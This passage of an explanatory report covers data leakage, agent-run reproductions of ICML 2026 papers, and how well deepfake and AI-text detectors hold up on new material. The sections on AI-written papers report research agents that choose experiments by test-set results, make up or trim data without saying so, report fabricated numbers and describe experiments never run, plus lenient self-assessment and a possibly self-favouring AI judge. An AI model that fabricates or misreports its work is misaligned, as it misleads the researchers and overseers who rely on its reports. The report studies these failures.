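In the reviews that give full figures, more than half the papers had leakage, yet the effects in these experiments are small. One reason for this contrast is that the reviews count trivial and severe leaks alike. Kapoor and Narayanan's "pre-processing" type includes filling in missing values, which made almost no difference in Sharma's test. It also includes oversampling before the split, which raised the AUROC by 0.247 when Roth had only 50 cases. From the number of papers with this type of leakage, a reader can't tell whether the errors were harmless or made the results worthless.

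The experiments also used data with fewer features per case than many of the papers did. Studies of genes or brain scans often have more features than patients. Choosing features on the whole dataset added almost nothing to the score in Roth's ordinary datasets, but it added 0.018 on average where there was more than one feature for every ten cases, and up to 0.10 where there were about as many features as cases. The textbook simulation has 100 features per case.

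Sample size matters too, although Roth's evidence is mixed. When Roth cut the same dataset down to different sizes, the gain from oversampling was 0.247 with 50 cases and 0.069 with 2,000. Roth also compared all the datasets in a statistical model and found almost no link between their size and the severity of a leak, but this is a weaker test because large datasets differ from small ones in other ways.

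Ignoring the order of time inflates scores most when the patterns in the data are changing. On 14 datasets with genuine dates, Roth compared tests on randomly chosen cases with tests in which the model trained only on earlier cases. Models scored 0.023 higher on average in the random tests, but they did better in only eight of the 14 datasets. For credit-card fraud, the gap was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 transactions and 0.013 in the full dataset. Roth also used 92 sets of currency prices as a control, because past prices are a poor guide to future ones, and the gap there was close to zero.

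Some of the most worrying leaks remain largely unmeasured. Neither study tested features that give away the outcome. Roth could test the effect of related cases, such as several records from one person, on only one dataset, where it was 0.01. Most public datasets omit the identifiers that would show which rows belong together. If related rows are in both the training and test sets even in the supposedly correct analysis, both scores are too high and the difference between them doesn't measure this inflation.

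Leaks in published papers probably also inflate scores more than the average leak does. A leak that adds 0.1 to a score, unlike one that adds 0.001, may be the reason a journal accepted the paper. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the civil-war studies, one model's advantage shrank by 0.13, more than almost any average inflation in these experiments.

Even a small leak can matter when a score is high or competing scores are close. If a deepfake detector has a reported AUROC of 0.95 and leakage contributed 0.02 of it, the detector will rank 7% of real-fake pairs wrongly instead of 5%, which is 40% more errors. Readers can't rely on the usual error bars to reveal the inflation. Roth found that standard 95% confidence intervals from cross-validation contained the true score only about 55% of the time, even without a deliberate leak.

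### Do the results apply to language models?

The figures probably don't apply to neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots and most deepfake detectors. Neither Roth's main experiments nor Sharma's used neural networks, and both researchers warn against generalising beyond tabular data. Some of the mechanisms do apply, though.

The clearest case is selection, where a developer tries many prompts, tools and versions of a model on the same benchmark and reports the best result. How much luck can raise that result depends on the number of test questions, and training the model on more text doesn't reduce it. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% would score about five percentage points too high in the best of ten independent attempts. The real inflation would usually be smaller, because different set-ups of one model tend to solve the same tasks.

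Memorisation is harder to predict. The models best able to store individual examples gained most from copied cases, and large language models can store a great deal. But one leaked question is a much smaller share of a language model's training text than a copied row is of a small table. Contamination of a large model could therefore have a smaller effect than Sharma's copied rows or the leak that Evertz and colleagues caused in a small code model. The effect could also be much larger if many websites repeat the same questions and answers.

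Ignoring time could be especially damaging in forecasting tests. If a researcher asks a language model to "predict" an election held before its training text ended, that text may include the result. Such a leak is more like an illegitimate feature than the gradual change in Roth's datasets, so the average gain of 0.023 doesn't show how large the error could be.

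## Attempts to rerun published results

In the leakage experiments, researchers made mistakes on purpose. To learn how much accidental mistakes matter, someone has to obtain a published paper's code and data and repeat the work. This is so laborious that people have usually done it for only a few papers at a time, but in 2026 AI agents attempted it for thousands of papers.

### Four papers on civil war

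Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four civil-war papers published between 2016 and 2019. The papers reported that complex models, such as random forests, did far better than logistic regression, with results that Princeton University describes as near-perfect.

The leaks had different sources, according to Princeton University. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Wang, wrongly reused a dataset with the missing values already filled in. Kaufman and colleagues used stand-ins for the outcome as model inputs.

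The harm from filling in missing values using the whole dataset depends on how many values are missing and what the procedure uses to estimate them. That is how it could produce an apparent breakthrough here despite making almost no difference in Sharma's experiments. Suppose a country's income is missing for a year in which a war began. A procedure that uses every column, including the one that records wars, will fill the gap with the low income typical of other war years. The model then "predicts" war from that low income. A random forest is better than logistic regression at combining many hints of this kind, which may be why the leak favoured the complex models.

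Correcting the leaks removed almost all of the complex models' advantage. Counting papers would have been misleading, because four studies in top journals agreed that the complex models were better, and three of them had made a similar mistake.

### Weak baselines

Other papers have no leak but use a weak baseline. The best-known study of this problem is McGreivy and Hakim's *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism* (2024), which concerns the equations that describe fluids, such as air flowing over a wing. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations, so the main attraction of machine learning is speed. A fair comparison matches the two methods on accuracy or running time and uses an efficient standard method.

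McGreivy and Hakim found 76 papers that claimed machine learning beat a standard method on fluid equations, and 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline. A baseline can be weak because the standard method is run to a higher accuracy than the model. For example, if a model takes one second to get within 1% of the right answer and a standard method takes 100 seconds to get within 0.01%, a paper could report that the model is 100 times faster, even if the standard method needs only two seconds to get within 1%. At equal accuracy, the model would be only twice as fast. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers were leaving out their unfavourable results.

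Language-model research has the same problem. *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026) discusses min-p, a method for choosing each next word from the probabilities a language model produces. Such methods are called samplers. The min-p paper was the 18th-highest-scoring submission to ICLR in 2025. One of Schaeffer's labmates spent three months trying to improve on min-p, then realised that almost any sampler could be made to look like the best one. A researcher can do this, even without noticing, by trying more settings for one sampler than for its rivals. The favoured sampler then gets more chances at a lucky score, as in Roth's experiments on picking the best of ten results.

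Rerunning the code wouldn't expose either problem, since it would repeat the same unfair comparison. A forecaster who treats each reported improvement as real will overestimate how fast the field is progressing.

### Two reruns of a machine-learning conference

ICML, a conference of similar standing to NeurIPS and ICLR, received 23,918 submissions in 2026 and chose 168 for oral presentations. SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, had AI agents examine all 168. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the agents downloaded code, models and data, ran the experiments, and checked the outputs against each claim in the paper. They completed 105 reruns and reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight.

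Another Chinese journalist, 程 (2026), reports the same 34 and eight in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, but out of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The right denominator is probably 92, because it comes with a specific rule for which papers to count, while 105 is the total number of reruns. The choice makes little difference, since eight papers are 9% of 92 and 8% of 105.

The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, a poor result for papers that reviewers had ranked in the top 1% of submissions. But SAI's business is reviewing research, so it benefits if peer review looks inadequate. It also counted experiments that never ran as failures.

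Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a much larger effort as a 19-day public contest with alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) invited anyone to use a coding agent to try to reproduce an ICML paper and publish a logbook of what it found. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers were fully reproducible. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

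These efforts and an earlier replication of highly cited AI studies, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, used different standards of success. The earlier replication selected 30 studies and dropped eight that needed data or hardware the researchers couldn't get. It reproduced six of the other 22 fully and five partly.

| Rerun | Papers | Standard of success | Papers that met it |
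|---|---|---|---|
| *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* | 22 | At least partly reproduced | 11 (50%) |
| SAI | 92 | More than 40% of claims reproduced | 34 (37%) |
| SAI | 92 | More than 80% of claims reproduced | 8 (9%) |
| Hugging Face | 2,226 | At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Hugging Face | 2,226 | Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |

Many of the failures in this table are not evidence about whether the claim is true, so it would be unfair to cite the table as showing that half of AI research holds up, or that a tenth does.

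### Why reruns fail

The simplest cause is missing code. Of the 168 ICML orals, 64 had no code that the public could use. In a random sample of 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025, 13 released no code. Papers that do release code may not release all of it. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent look for the code behind each result in that sample. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

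Code can also stop working when other software it relies on changes or disappears. SAI's agents ran into this problem, known as broken dependencies. Four of the papers used models that their developers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. Withdrawn models are a particular problem for research on commercial language models, and they affect safety tests as much as other tests.

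Cost is another obstacle. SAI estimates that fully rerunning an ICML oral costs a median of about $8,900 in computing time. Seventeen of the 105 would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. Contestants at home therefore often ran smaller versions of the experiments, which Hugging Face labelled "toy" reproductions. A method may affect small and large models differently, so a toy result is weak evidence for or against a paper. *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, one contestant's logbook, describes a test in which a language model attempted ten maths problems, chosen because most ICML papers about language models claim some improvement in accuracy, reasoning or efficiency. Such a generic test provides very little evidence about any particular paper.

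Some results are wrong. One ICML paper claimed its method trained 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another included a table of scores from a judge model that did not appear in the code, and no script could produce the scores. The Hugging Face contest turned up a faulty theorem about robustness, a formula in the code that did not match the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes inputs equally long. Abid reports that some authors confirmed the errors and began correcting them.

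Leaving out experiments that never ran, stopped early or exceeded the available hardware raises SAI's median share of claims reproduced per paper from about 30% to between 42% and 50%. This suggests that practical problems caused a substantial part of the shortfall. Even so, in the typical paper the agents could reproduce no more than half of the claims they properly tested.

Sharing materials seems to make results much easier to reproduce. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, 86% of the studies with public code and data were at least partly reproducible. Sharing may not be the cause, since researchers who are confident in their work may be more willing to share it.

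### How often the agents are wrong

An agent that fails to reproduce a result may have misread the paper or introduced a bug. K-Dense, an AI company, cites a 2026 study by Alizadeh and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude Code reproduced 78% of a set of papers. This shows that agents can reproduce published results, but not whether the other 22% failed because of flaws in the papers or mistakes by the agent.

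The contest offers a better test, because several agents often examined the same claim. When ProCreations, who came second, posted about the result, someone replied with a recount of the contest's public records. It showed 405 claims, across 240 papers, that some agents had verified and others had falsified. Of the 267 claims ProCreations had falsified, 142 were marked verified in someone else's logbook.

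One of these conflicts shows how two careful agents can disagree. A paper stated a mathematical result for a range of settings up to and including 2/3. One agent tried four settings between 0.1 and 0.5, dismissed a mismatch at 0.66 as slow convergence, and received the verdict "verified". ProCreations's agent tried exactly 2/3, found that the result failed there, and received "falsified". If that calculation is right, the result as stated is false, but it may still hold almost everywhere in the range. The judge, a language model called GLM-5.2, assessed only the evidence in each logbook, so its verdicts apply to the logbooks rather than the papers.

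The rules also rewarded speed. A full falsification earned the same two points as a full reproduction, so contestants had no reason to favour either, but they had a reason to submit as many definite verdicts as possible. The winner submitted 363 logbooks and ProCreations 352, or about 19 a day each, which is more papers than a person could have read closely. Abid acknowledges that later review disproved some of the claimed falsifications, and concludes that agents still need human oversight.

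The judge verified 91% of the claims in the winning entry, compared with about 30% for the typical paper SAI's agents tried to reproduce. Contestants could choose papers that were easy to check, whereas the agents had a fixed list and got no credit for experiments they couldn't run. Contestants could also replace a commercial model with a comparable open one and still have the result counted as a full reproduction. Because the procedures were so different, neither figure is a good estimate of the share of published claims that are true.

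Agents seem more reliable when they only compare a paper with its code, a task that has fairly definite answers, as GPT-5's formula checks did. In the NeurIPS audit, the agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code, a median of seven per paper. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of these reports and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial ones count as mistakes.

For now, a failed rerun by an agent is reason to look at a paper more closely, but not to reject it. However, people can follow up only a few of these cases. The human-run Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge accepted 16 papers for its day at NeurIPS (*MLRC 2026*, 2026).

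### Papers written by AI

AI agents now write papers as well as check them. Even the earliest systems could carry out a whole project, from choosing a hypothesis to drafting the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, followed ordinary scientific rules.

Luo and colleagues invented a task that the underlying language models couldn't have memorised. The systems had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. To catch any system that looked at the test answers, they deliberately made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong. With 20% wrong, a system that learned the rule perfectly should score about 80%, so a much higher score would mean that it had seen the answers.

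Neither system cheated in this way. But both ran several experiments and chose which to report using a scoring mechanism that had access to the test results. This mechanism tended to select experiments with strong test scores even when their training or validation results were weak. This kind of selection raised scores the most in Roth's main experiments. Both systems also sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the paper. When they had to pick four of 20 benchmarks, they tended to choose either the easy ones, on which earlier methods had scored well, or the first few on the list.

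In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured how often AI-written papers report something their code doesn't support. They collected 144 papers with code from three automated research systems and Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. A coding agent extracted 6,978 numerical results and figure labels, then checked each against the code, running the code where necessary. It verified 50%, could not settle 29%, and classed 21% as fabricated.

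Chen and colleagues use "fabricated" for any mismatch between a paper and what its code does or produces. This is broader than the word's ordinary meaning, because it includes honest bugs and wrongly coded formulas. The worst cases do fit the ordinary meaning. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, which its program had produced by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Based on the proportions that Chen and colleagues give for each cause, about 8% of all the claims used hard-coded, simulated or mock values in place of real ones.

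The 21% average also depends heavily on which papers are included. The rate was 0.4% for the 2026 system FARS, 54% for papers that the Agents4Science conference rejected, and about 12% for papers it accepted. The lower rate for accepted papers doesn't mean that reviewers picked reliable work, because the agent could verify only 20% of the claims in them, compared with 30% in rejected papers, and couldn't settle most of the rest.

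Six researchers examined the 144 fabrications that the agent reported in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of them. They didn't search for ones it had missed, so the true rate could be higher.

### Frontier agents on open problems

Most of those papers came from older models, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, to suggest unpublished follow-ups to their own work in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The scientists also listed the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They were given the conditions and had no time limit.

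None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 (84%) failed the research integrity part. Most often, a paper described work the agent had never done, didn't match its own code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. The agents were too lenient in 58 of 64 self-assessments, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper had to pass every item that counted towards the integrity check, so one untraceable number could fail it. Lee and colleagues didn't run the same check on any human-written papers. Many would probably fail, given that the NeurIPS audit found a median of seven discrepancies per paper and complete code for very few. The 84% figure therefore can't show that AI agents are less honest than human researchers, although people are surely less likely to describe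 experiments that never happened.

The judge was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents and had by far the best record. It passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, while the other eight agents together passed on 10 of 120. Astra may have been the most careful researcher, or it may have been lenient towards writing like its own. If it was lenient, the true number of failures is higher than 114.

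### What this does to the supply of evidence

Conference reviewers were overloaded before agents began writing papers. If agents add many more papers, and a fifth or even a twentieth of the results in them don't match the code, readers who can't check the results will have less reason to trust any particular paper.

Reading the papers more carefully won't solve this problem. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for the faults they had studied. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Chen and colleagues found that AI reviewers, which mostly analyse the text, missed over 85% of the fabrications in the Agents4Science papers.

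Some people expect AI to speed up AI research, which would bring other dangers sooner, and they look for signs of this in AI-written papers. Anyone who judges AI agents by how convincing their papers are will overestimate what the agents can do. If agents wrote the study that tested a safeguard, a convincing paper could also make the safeguard look more effective than it is.

Checking AI-written work may be easier than checking human work, though, because an agent can record everything it does. Lee and colleagues' agents took 1,943 hours to produce their papers, and the judge, which had the logs, assessed the papers in 63 hours. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their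 own claims before publication.

A ledger can show that a number came from a real experiment, but not that the experiment was a fair test. The min-p comparison could have had perfect records and still unfairly favoured one sampler. An agent trying to deceive could also falsify its logs, although the failures in these studies were mostly cruder, and the agents' own files were enough to reveal them.

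## Detectors of deepfakes and AI-written text, tested on new material

Rerunning a detector's code can reproduce its published score even if the detector fails on fakes made with newer tools. When researchers tried published detectors on new material, most academic deepfake detectors did far worse than on their original tests, and many did little better than guessing. Early detectors of AI-written text were unreliable, but a few commercial ones now make very few errors in independent tests.

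### How a deepfake detector learns

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI. Academics usually train video detectors on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset. Its standard training set has 720 real videos and 2,880 fakes, made by altering faces with four methods. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called GenD, which follows a typical procedure. Software picks 32 frames from each video and crops each one to the largest face. The detector scores every frame, and the average is the video's score.

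On test videos made with the same four methods, the best version of GenD has an AUROC of 0.989. Because this test is easy, researchers also try detectors on datasets that weren't used in training. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same version averages 0.904 across 15 such datasets. This average is weaker evidence that GenD will cope with new fakes than it looks, because most of the 15 datasets, like the training data, were made by generating a face and pasting it into a real frame.

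The pasting step is called alpha blending. Each pixel of the finished frame is

I = M × F + (1 − M) × B

where F is the new face, B is the original frame, and M is a mask that equals 1 inside the face and 0 outside it. Around the edge of the mask, the two images don't quite match, which leaves a faint seam. Yermakov and colleagues argue that detectors mostly look for this seam, and they tested the idea in several ways:

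- They replaced the fakes in nine datasets with real images blended with slightly distorted copies of themselves. No AI had generated any part of these images, yet two leading detectors still flagged them, with average AUROCs above 0.97.
- They brightened the face in real videos by 10% and pasted it back with a sharp edge. GenD separated these from untouched videos almost perfectly. When they blurred the edge, they had to brighten the face by about 60% to get the same result.
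- They retrained a detector with self-blended images labelled "real", so that a seam no longer meant a fake. Its average AUROC fell from 0.893 to 0.828.

The seam clearly matters, but a detector trained to disregard it still scored 0.828, so it must either use other cues or not have fully unlearned this one. Even so, the hypothesis predicts well which fakes will be hard to detect. Six detectors averaged 0.898 on a lip-syncing method that pastes the face back, 0.609 on an animation method that doesn't, and 0.468 on faces generated whole. Videos that AI systems generate from written descriptions also lack a seam.

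### Fakes collected from social media

The first large field test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Most of the material came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service whose first users were journalists and fact-checkers. A team of seven traced the items to their sources, labelled them real or fake, and dropped those it couldn't classify.

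The team tried three open-source detectors on each medium and compared the results with the same detectors' scores on their original test data.

| Medium | Average AUROC, original tests | Average AUROC, 2024 material | Fall stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% |

The percentages are relative falls. An image detector whose AUROC went from 0.98 to 0.53 lost 0.45, which is 46% of 0.98, and the paper averages this figure over the three detectors. The averages for audio and images agree with the paper's detailed results, but the video results give a fall of 41%, not 50%. Both figures understate the failure, because an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a detector that falls by 50% from a perfect score does no better than chance. The detectors lost about nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing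 on video and images, and nearly all of it on audio.

The material was probably harder to classify than the average fake online, because people tended to submit things they couldn't judge themselves. The test is therefore a better guide to how a detector would do on the material fact-checkers see than on everything posted to a social network.

Commercial detectors did much better. The best had AUROCs of 0.79 on video, 0.93 on audio and 0.90 on images, and the vendors hadn't seen the test data. The audio figure may be too high, because Chandra and colleagues consulted commercial detectors when labelling some of the recordings. No commercial tool reached 90% accuracy, which they estimate is the least a trained analyst would achieve. They base that estimate on how often two labellers agreed, but both labellers can be wrong when they agree.

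Retraining on 60% of the new collection also raised scores on the rest, from 0.63 to 0.82 for the best video detector and from 0.58 to 0.92 for the best audio detector. Much of the original failure therefore came from outdated training data, not from deepfakes having become undetectable. But the retrained detectors were tested only on other fakes from the same 2024 collection, so their scores could also drop on newer fakes.

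Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found similar results for political deepfakes. In *Fit for Purpose?*, they tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025. The best academic or government-funded detector had an AUROC of 0.748 on images and 0.737 on video. Three commercial tools exceeded 0.95 on images, but the best commercial score on video was 0.780.

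GPT-5, a general-purpose model, beat all of these specialised tools, scoring 0.966 on images and 0.853 on video. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models such as GPT-5 may do well partly because they can retrieve information from the internet. If GPT-5 did so, it could have found existing fact-checks of famous fakes, but it couldn't do that for a new fake that nobody has checked yet.

Accuracy figures from this test need care because about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos were fake. A program that labels everything fake would achieve those accuracies. Only four of nine commercial tools did better than that on images, and none did on video. Several companies advertise accuracy above 98%, but four of the tools tested were below 65%. The collection contains only about 32 real images and 32 real videos, too few to measure a false positive rate well.

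Newer fakes can defeat detectors even when they are face swaps. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made over 500,000 images with modern face-swapping tools and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUROC above 0.60. Sumsub, an identity-checking company with a commercial interest in the subject, hosts their code, but the finding is consistent with the independent ones.

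### Video generated from scratch

The most demanding of these tests is *DF26*, from September 2026. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues collected 271 real clips of people speaking in public and used seven recent video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, to make 2,420 fake clips from descriptions or opening frames of the real ones. They ran nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, and compared their scores with those on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 dataset of swapped and animated faces.

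| Detector | AUROC on Celeb-DF++ | AUROC on DF26 |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 0.943 | 0.498 |
| PwTF-DVD | 0.923 | 0.631 |
| GenD-PE | 0.899 | 0.697 |
| DFD-HR | 0.816 | 0.635 |
| Effort | 0.787 | 0.440 |

The detector that was best on the older fakes did no better than chance on the new ones. GenD-PE did best on DF26, with a score of 0.697. Two of the people behind DF26 also built GenD, so it would be good for others to repeat the comparison.

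Some results were worse than guessing. On clips from commercial generators, the detector DFD-FCG had an AUROC of 0.345, so it usually rated a fake as more genuine than a real video. Perhaps the polished clips have fewer of the flaws it learned to detect than real footage does.

Shykula and colleagues also retrained GenD-PE on clips from a single open-source generator. Its AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 on Veo, neither of which it had seen in training, but it didn't improve on Kling. When they trained it on a different generator, its average score fell. Retraining worked better in *SynthForensics* (2026), where seven of nine detectors retrained on synthetic video scored above 0.99 and lost only one to three points on text-to-video generators missing from their training data. Their scores fell to between 0.81 and 0.96 when the real footage also came from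 a different source. The DF26 retraining may understate what a developer with a larger, more varied training set could do, because it used one generator, one type of scene and only 71 real clips.

People struggled with DF26 too, though less than Shykula and colleagues suggest. In 232 sessions, volunteers watched five-second clips without sound and identified 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% of those from Celeb-DF++. Shykula and colleagues call 52.6% "near chance" and claim in their subtitle that we can't tell fake from real anymore. But the volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have called about the same share of the fakes fake. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, they were right about 64% of the time, which is poor but clearly better than guessing.

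One generator did fool the volunteers completely. They flagged 25.2% of its clips as fake, about the same share as for real footage. Three of the detectors had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on those clips, so software can detect traces that people can't see.

### What the old scores measured

*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (Pagon, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately simple method to examine what detectors' high scores measure if the detectors fail on new material. The researchers took general-purpose models trained on ordinary video, images or speech, but not to spot fakes, and left them unchanged. These models turn each clip into a long list of numbers. The researchers then added a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

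On a video benchmark, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.885, while the best specialised detector had 0.898. On images, the classifier had 0.797 and the best specialised detector 0.830. Pagon and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks mostly reward a general grasp of images or video, and that a high score doesn't prove skill at spotting forgery. They seem right about what the scores can prove, but the simple classifier may still have used real traces of AI generation, since a general-purpose model may well represent them.

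The comparison also makes the simple method look better than it is. A large model processes its input in dozens of layers, and Pagon and colleagues tried a classifier on each layer and reported the one that did best on the test data. On the image benchmark, scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the layer. This is the kind of selection Roth measured, and someone trying to detect new fakes wouldn't know which layer to choose.

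The video classifier was trained on fakes from one generator, Open-Sora, and tested on fakes from 31. Its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, and it tended to do better on generators whose output resembled Open-Sora's. A benchmark's average score therefore depends on how many of its fakes resemble the training fakes, much as a protein model's score depends on how many of its test proteins are related to those it was trained on.

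Real and fake items can also differ for reasons unrelated to forgery. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a benchmark of millions of images. If the real photographs are more heavily compressed than the fakes, a detector can score well by measuring compression, but it will fail once a social network compresses real and fake images alike.

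Averaging a detector's AUROC over several benchmarks can also hide worse performance on a mix of them. Suppose a detector gives real videos in one dataset a score of 0.1 and fakes 0.3, while in a second dataset it gives real videos 0.6 and fakes 0.8. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 on each. But when the two datasets are mixed, the real videos from the second score higher than the fakes from the first, and the AUROC drops to 0.75. In *When AUC Misleads*, Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026) found on seven datasets that the usual average consistently overstates performance on mixed material.

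Yermakov and colleagues (2025) found that academic datasets haven't become steadily harder, and that detectors trained on old but varied data can do well on newer datasets. A benchmark's age alone therefore isn't decisive. Detectors do poorly when new fakes lack the features they learned to recognise.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes, which is its sensitivity (another name for the true positive rate), and correctly passes 95% of real videos, which is its specificity. A platform runs it on 10,000 videos, of which 1%, or 100, are fake. The detector flags 95 of the fakes. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real videos, which is 495. Of its 590 flags, only 95 are correct, or 16%. In general,

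share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If half the videos were fake, 95% of the flags would be correct. Benchmarks usually contain a large share of fakes (90% in DF26), so the proportion of correct flags in a benchmark is a poor guide to the proportion in ordinary use.

Flags from a weaker detector are almost worthless. When GenD-PE is set to make both kinds of error equally often on DF26, it misclassifies 36% of real videos and 36% of fakes. On the same 10,000 videos, it would flag about 64 fakes and 3,550 real ones, so under 2% of its flags would be correct, compared with 1% for videos picked at random.

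Whether 16% is good enough depends on how the detector is used. It would greatly help a fact-checking team, which could review 590 videos instead of 10,000 and still find 95 of the 100 fakes. But a platform that automatically deleted every flagged video would mostly delete genuine ones.

Users could raise the cut-off to get fewer of these false alarms, though they would miss more fakes, but many never change the default setting. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 image detectors on only 100 images and found that detectors with a high AUROC often didn't make good decisions at their default settings. In the study of political deepfakes, Hive Moderation had the best AUROC of the three commercial tools tested on video, but it missed 66% of the fakes at its default setting.

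### Detectors of AI-written text

Text detectors got their bad reputation early. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested several on essays by people whose first language wasn't English. According to Pangram, which sells a newer detector, all of the detectors wrongly flagged the same one in five essays, and nearly every essay was flagged by at least one. Many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and phrases. Another 2023 paper tested 14 tools and judged them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*.

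Later tests by outsiders found that some tools had become much better, but that accuracy varied widely between products. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. According to Chicago Booth, their business school, they used about 2,000 human-written passages, including news articles, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write similar ones. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* reports that Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were close to zero on medium and long passages, and that the other two commercial tools, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts. Those two did worse on very short texts and on AI text that another program had disguised. The open-source detector misclassified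 up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's summary of the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

Epoch AI, a research group, later tested the same three commercial tools on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. The tools missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text, but considerably more when the model had samples of an author's writing to imitate. Originality.ai's 3.8% is several times the rate Jabarian and Imas found on longer passages. These independent tests may disagree because the texts or the versions of the tool differed.

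*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest recent test, covering over 36,000 documents from 24 datasets. Pangram's latest version caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a written instruction, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One author works for Pangram, but the datasets are public, so anyone can check the result.

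A detector that makes no errors on n human texts could still plausibly have a false positive rate as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The table gives this upper limit for three tests in which Pangram flagged no human text as AI-written, including a small check in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). The last column assumes that 1% of documents are AI-written and that the detector catches 97% of them.

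| Test | Human texts, none flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate | Share of flags correct at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 1.5% | 40% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0.6% | 62% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0.03% | 97% |

Most of a detector's accusations could therefore be false even if it had a perfect result on 200 texts. Epoch AI's test, with 495 texts, is large enough to rule that out, but only the largest test shows that nearly all accusations would be correct, and only for texts like those it used. Desai and colleagues excluded texts that weren't in English. They also tested the general-purpose models on news articles published after the models' release. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram had labelled human. At that rate, only about two-thirds of flags would be correct if 1% of articles were AI-written. But some of the flagged articles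 may have been AI-written, and because Pangram supplied the labels, this check couldn't reveal Pangram's own false positives.

### Mixed writing

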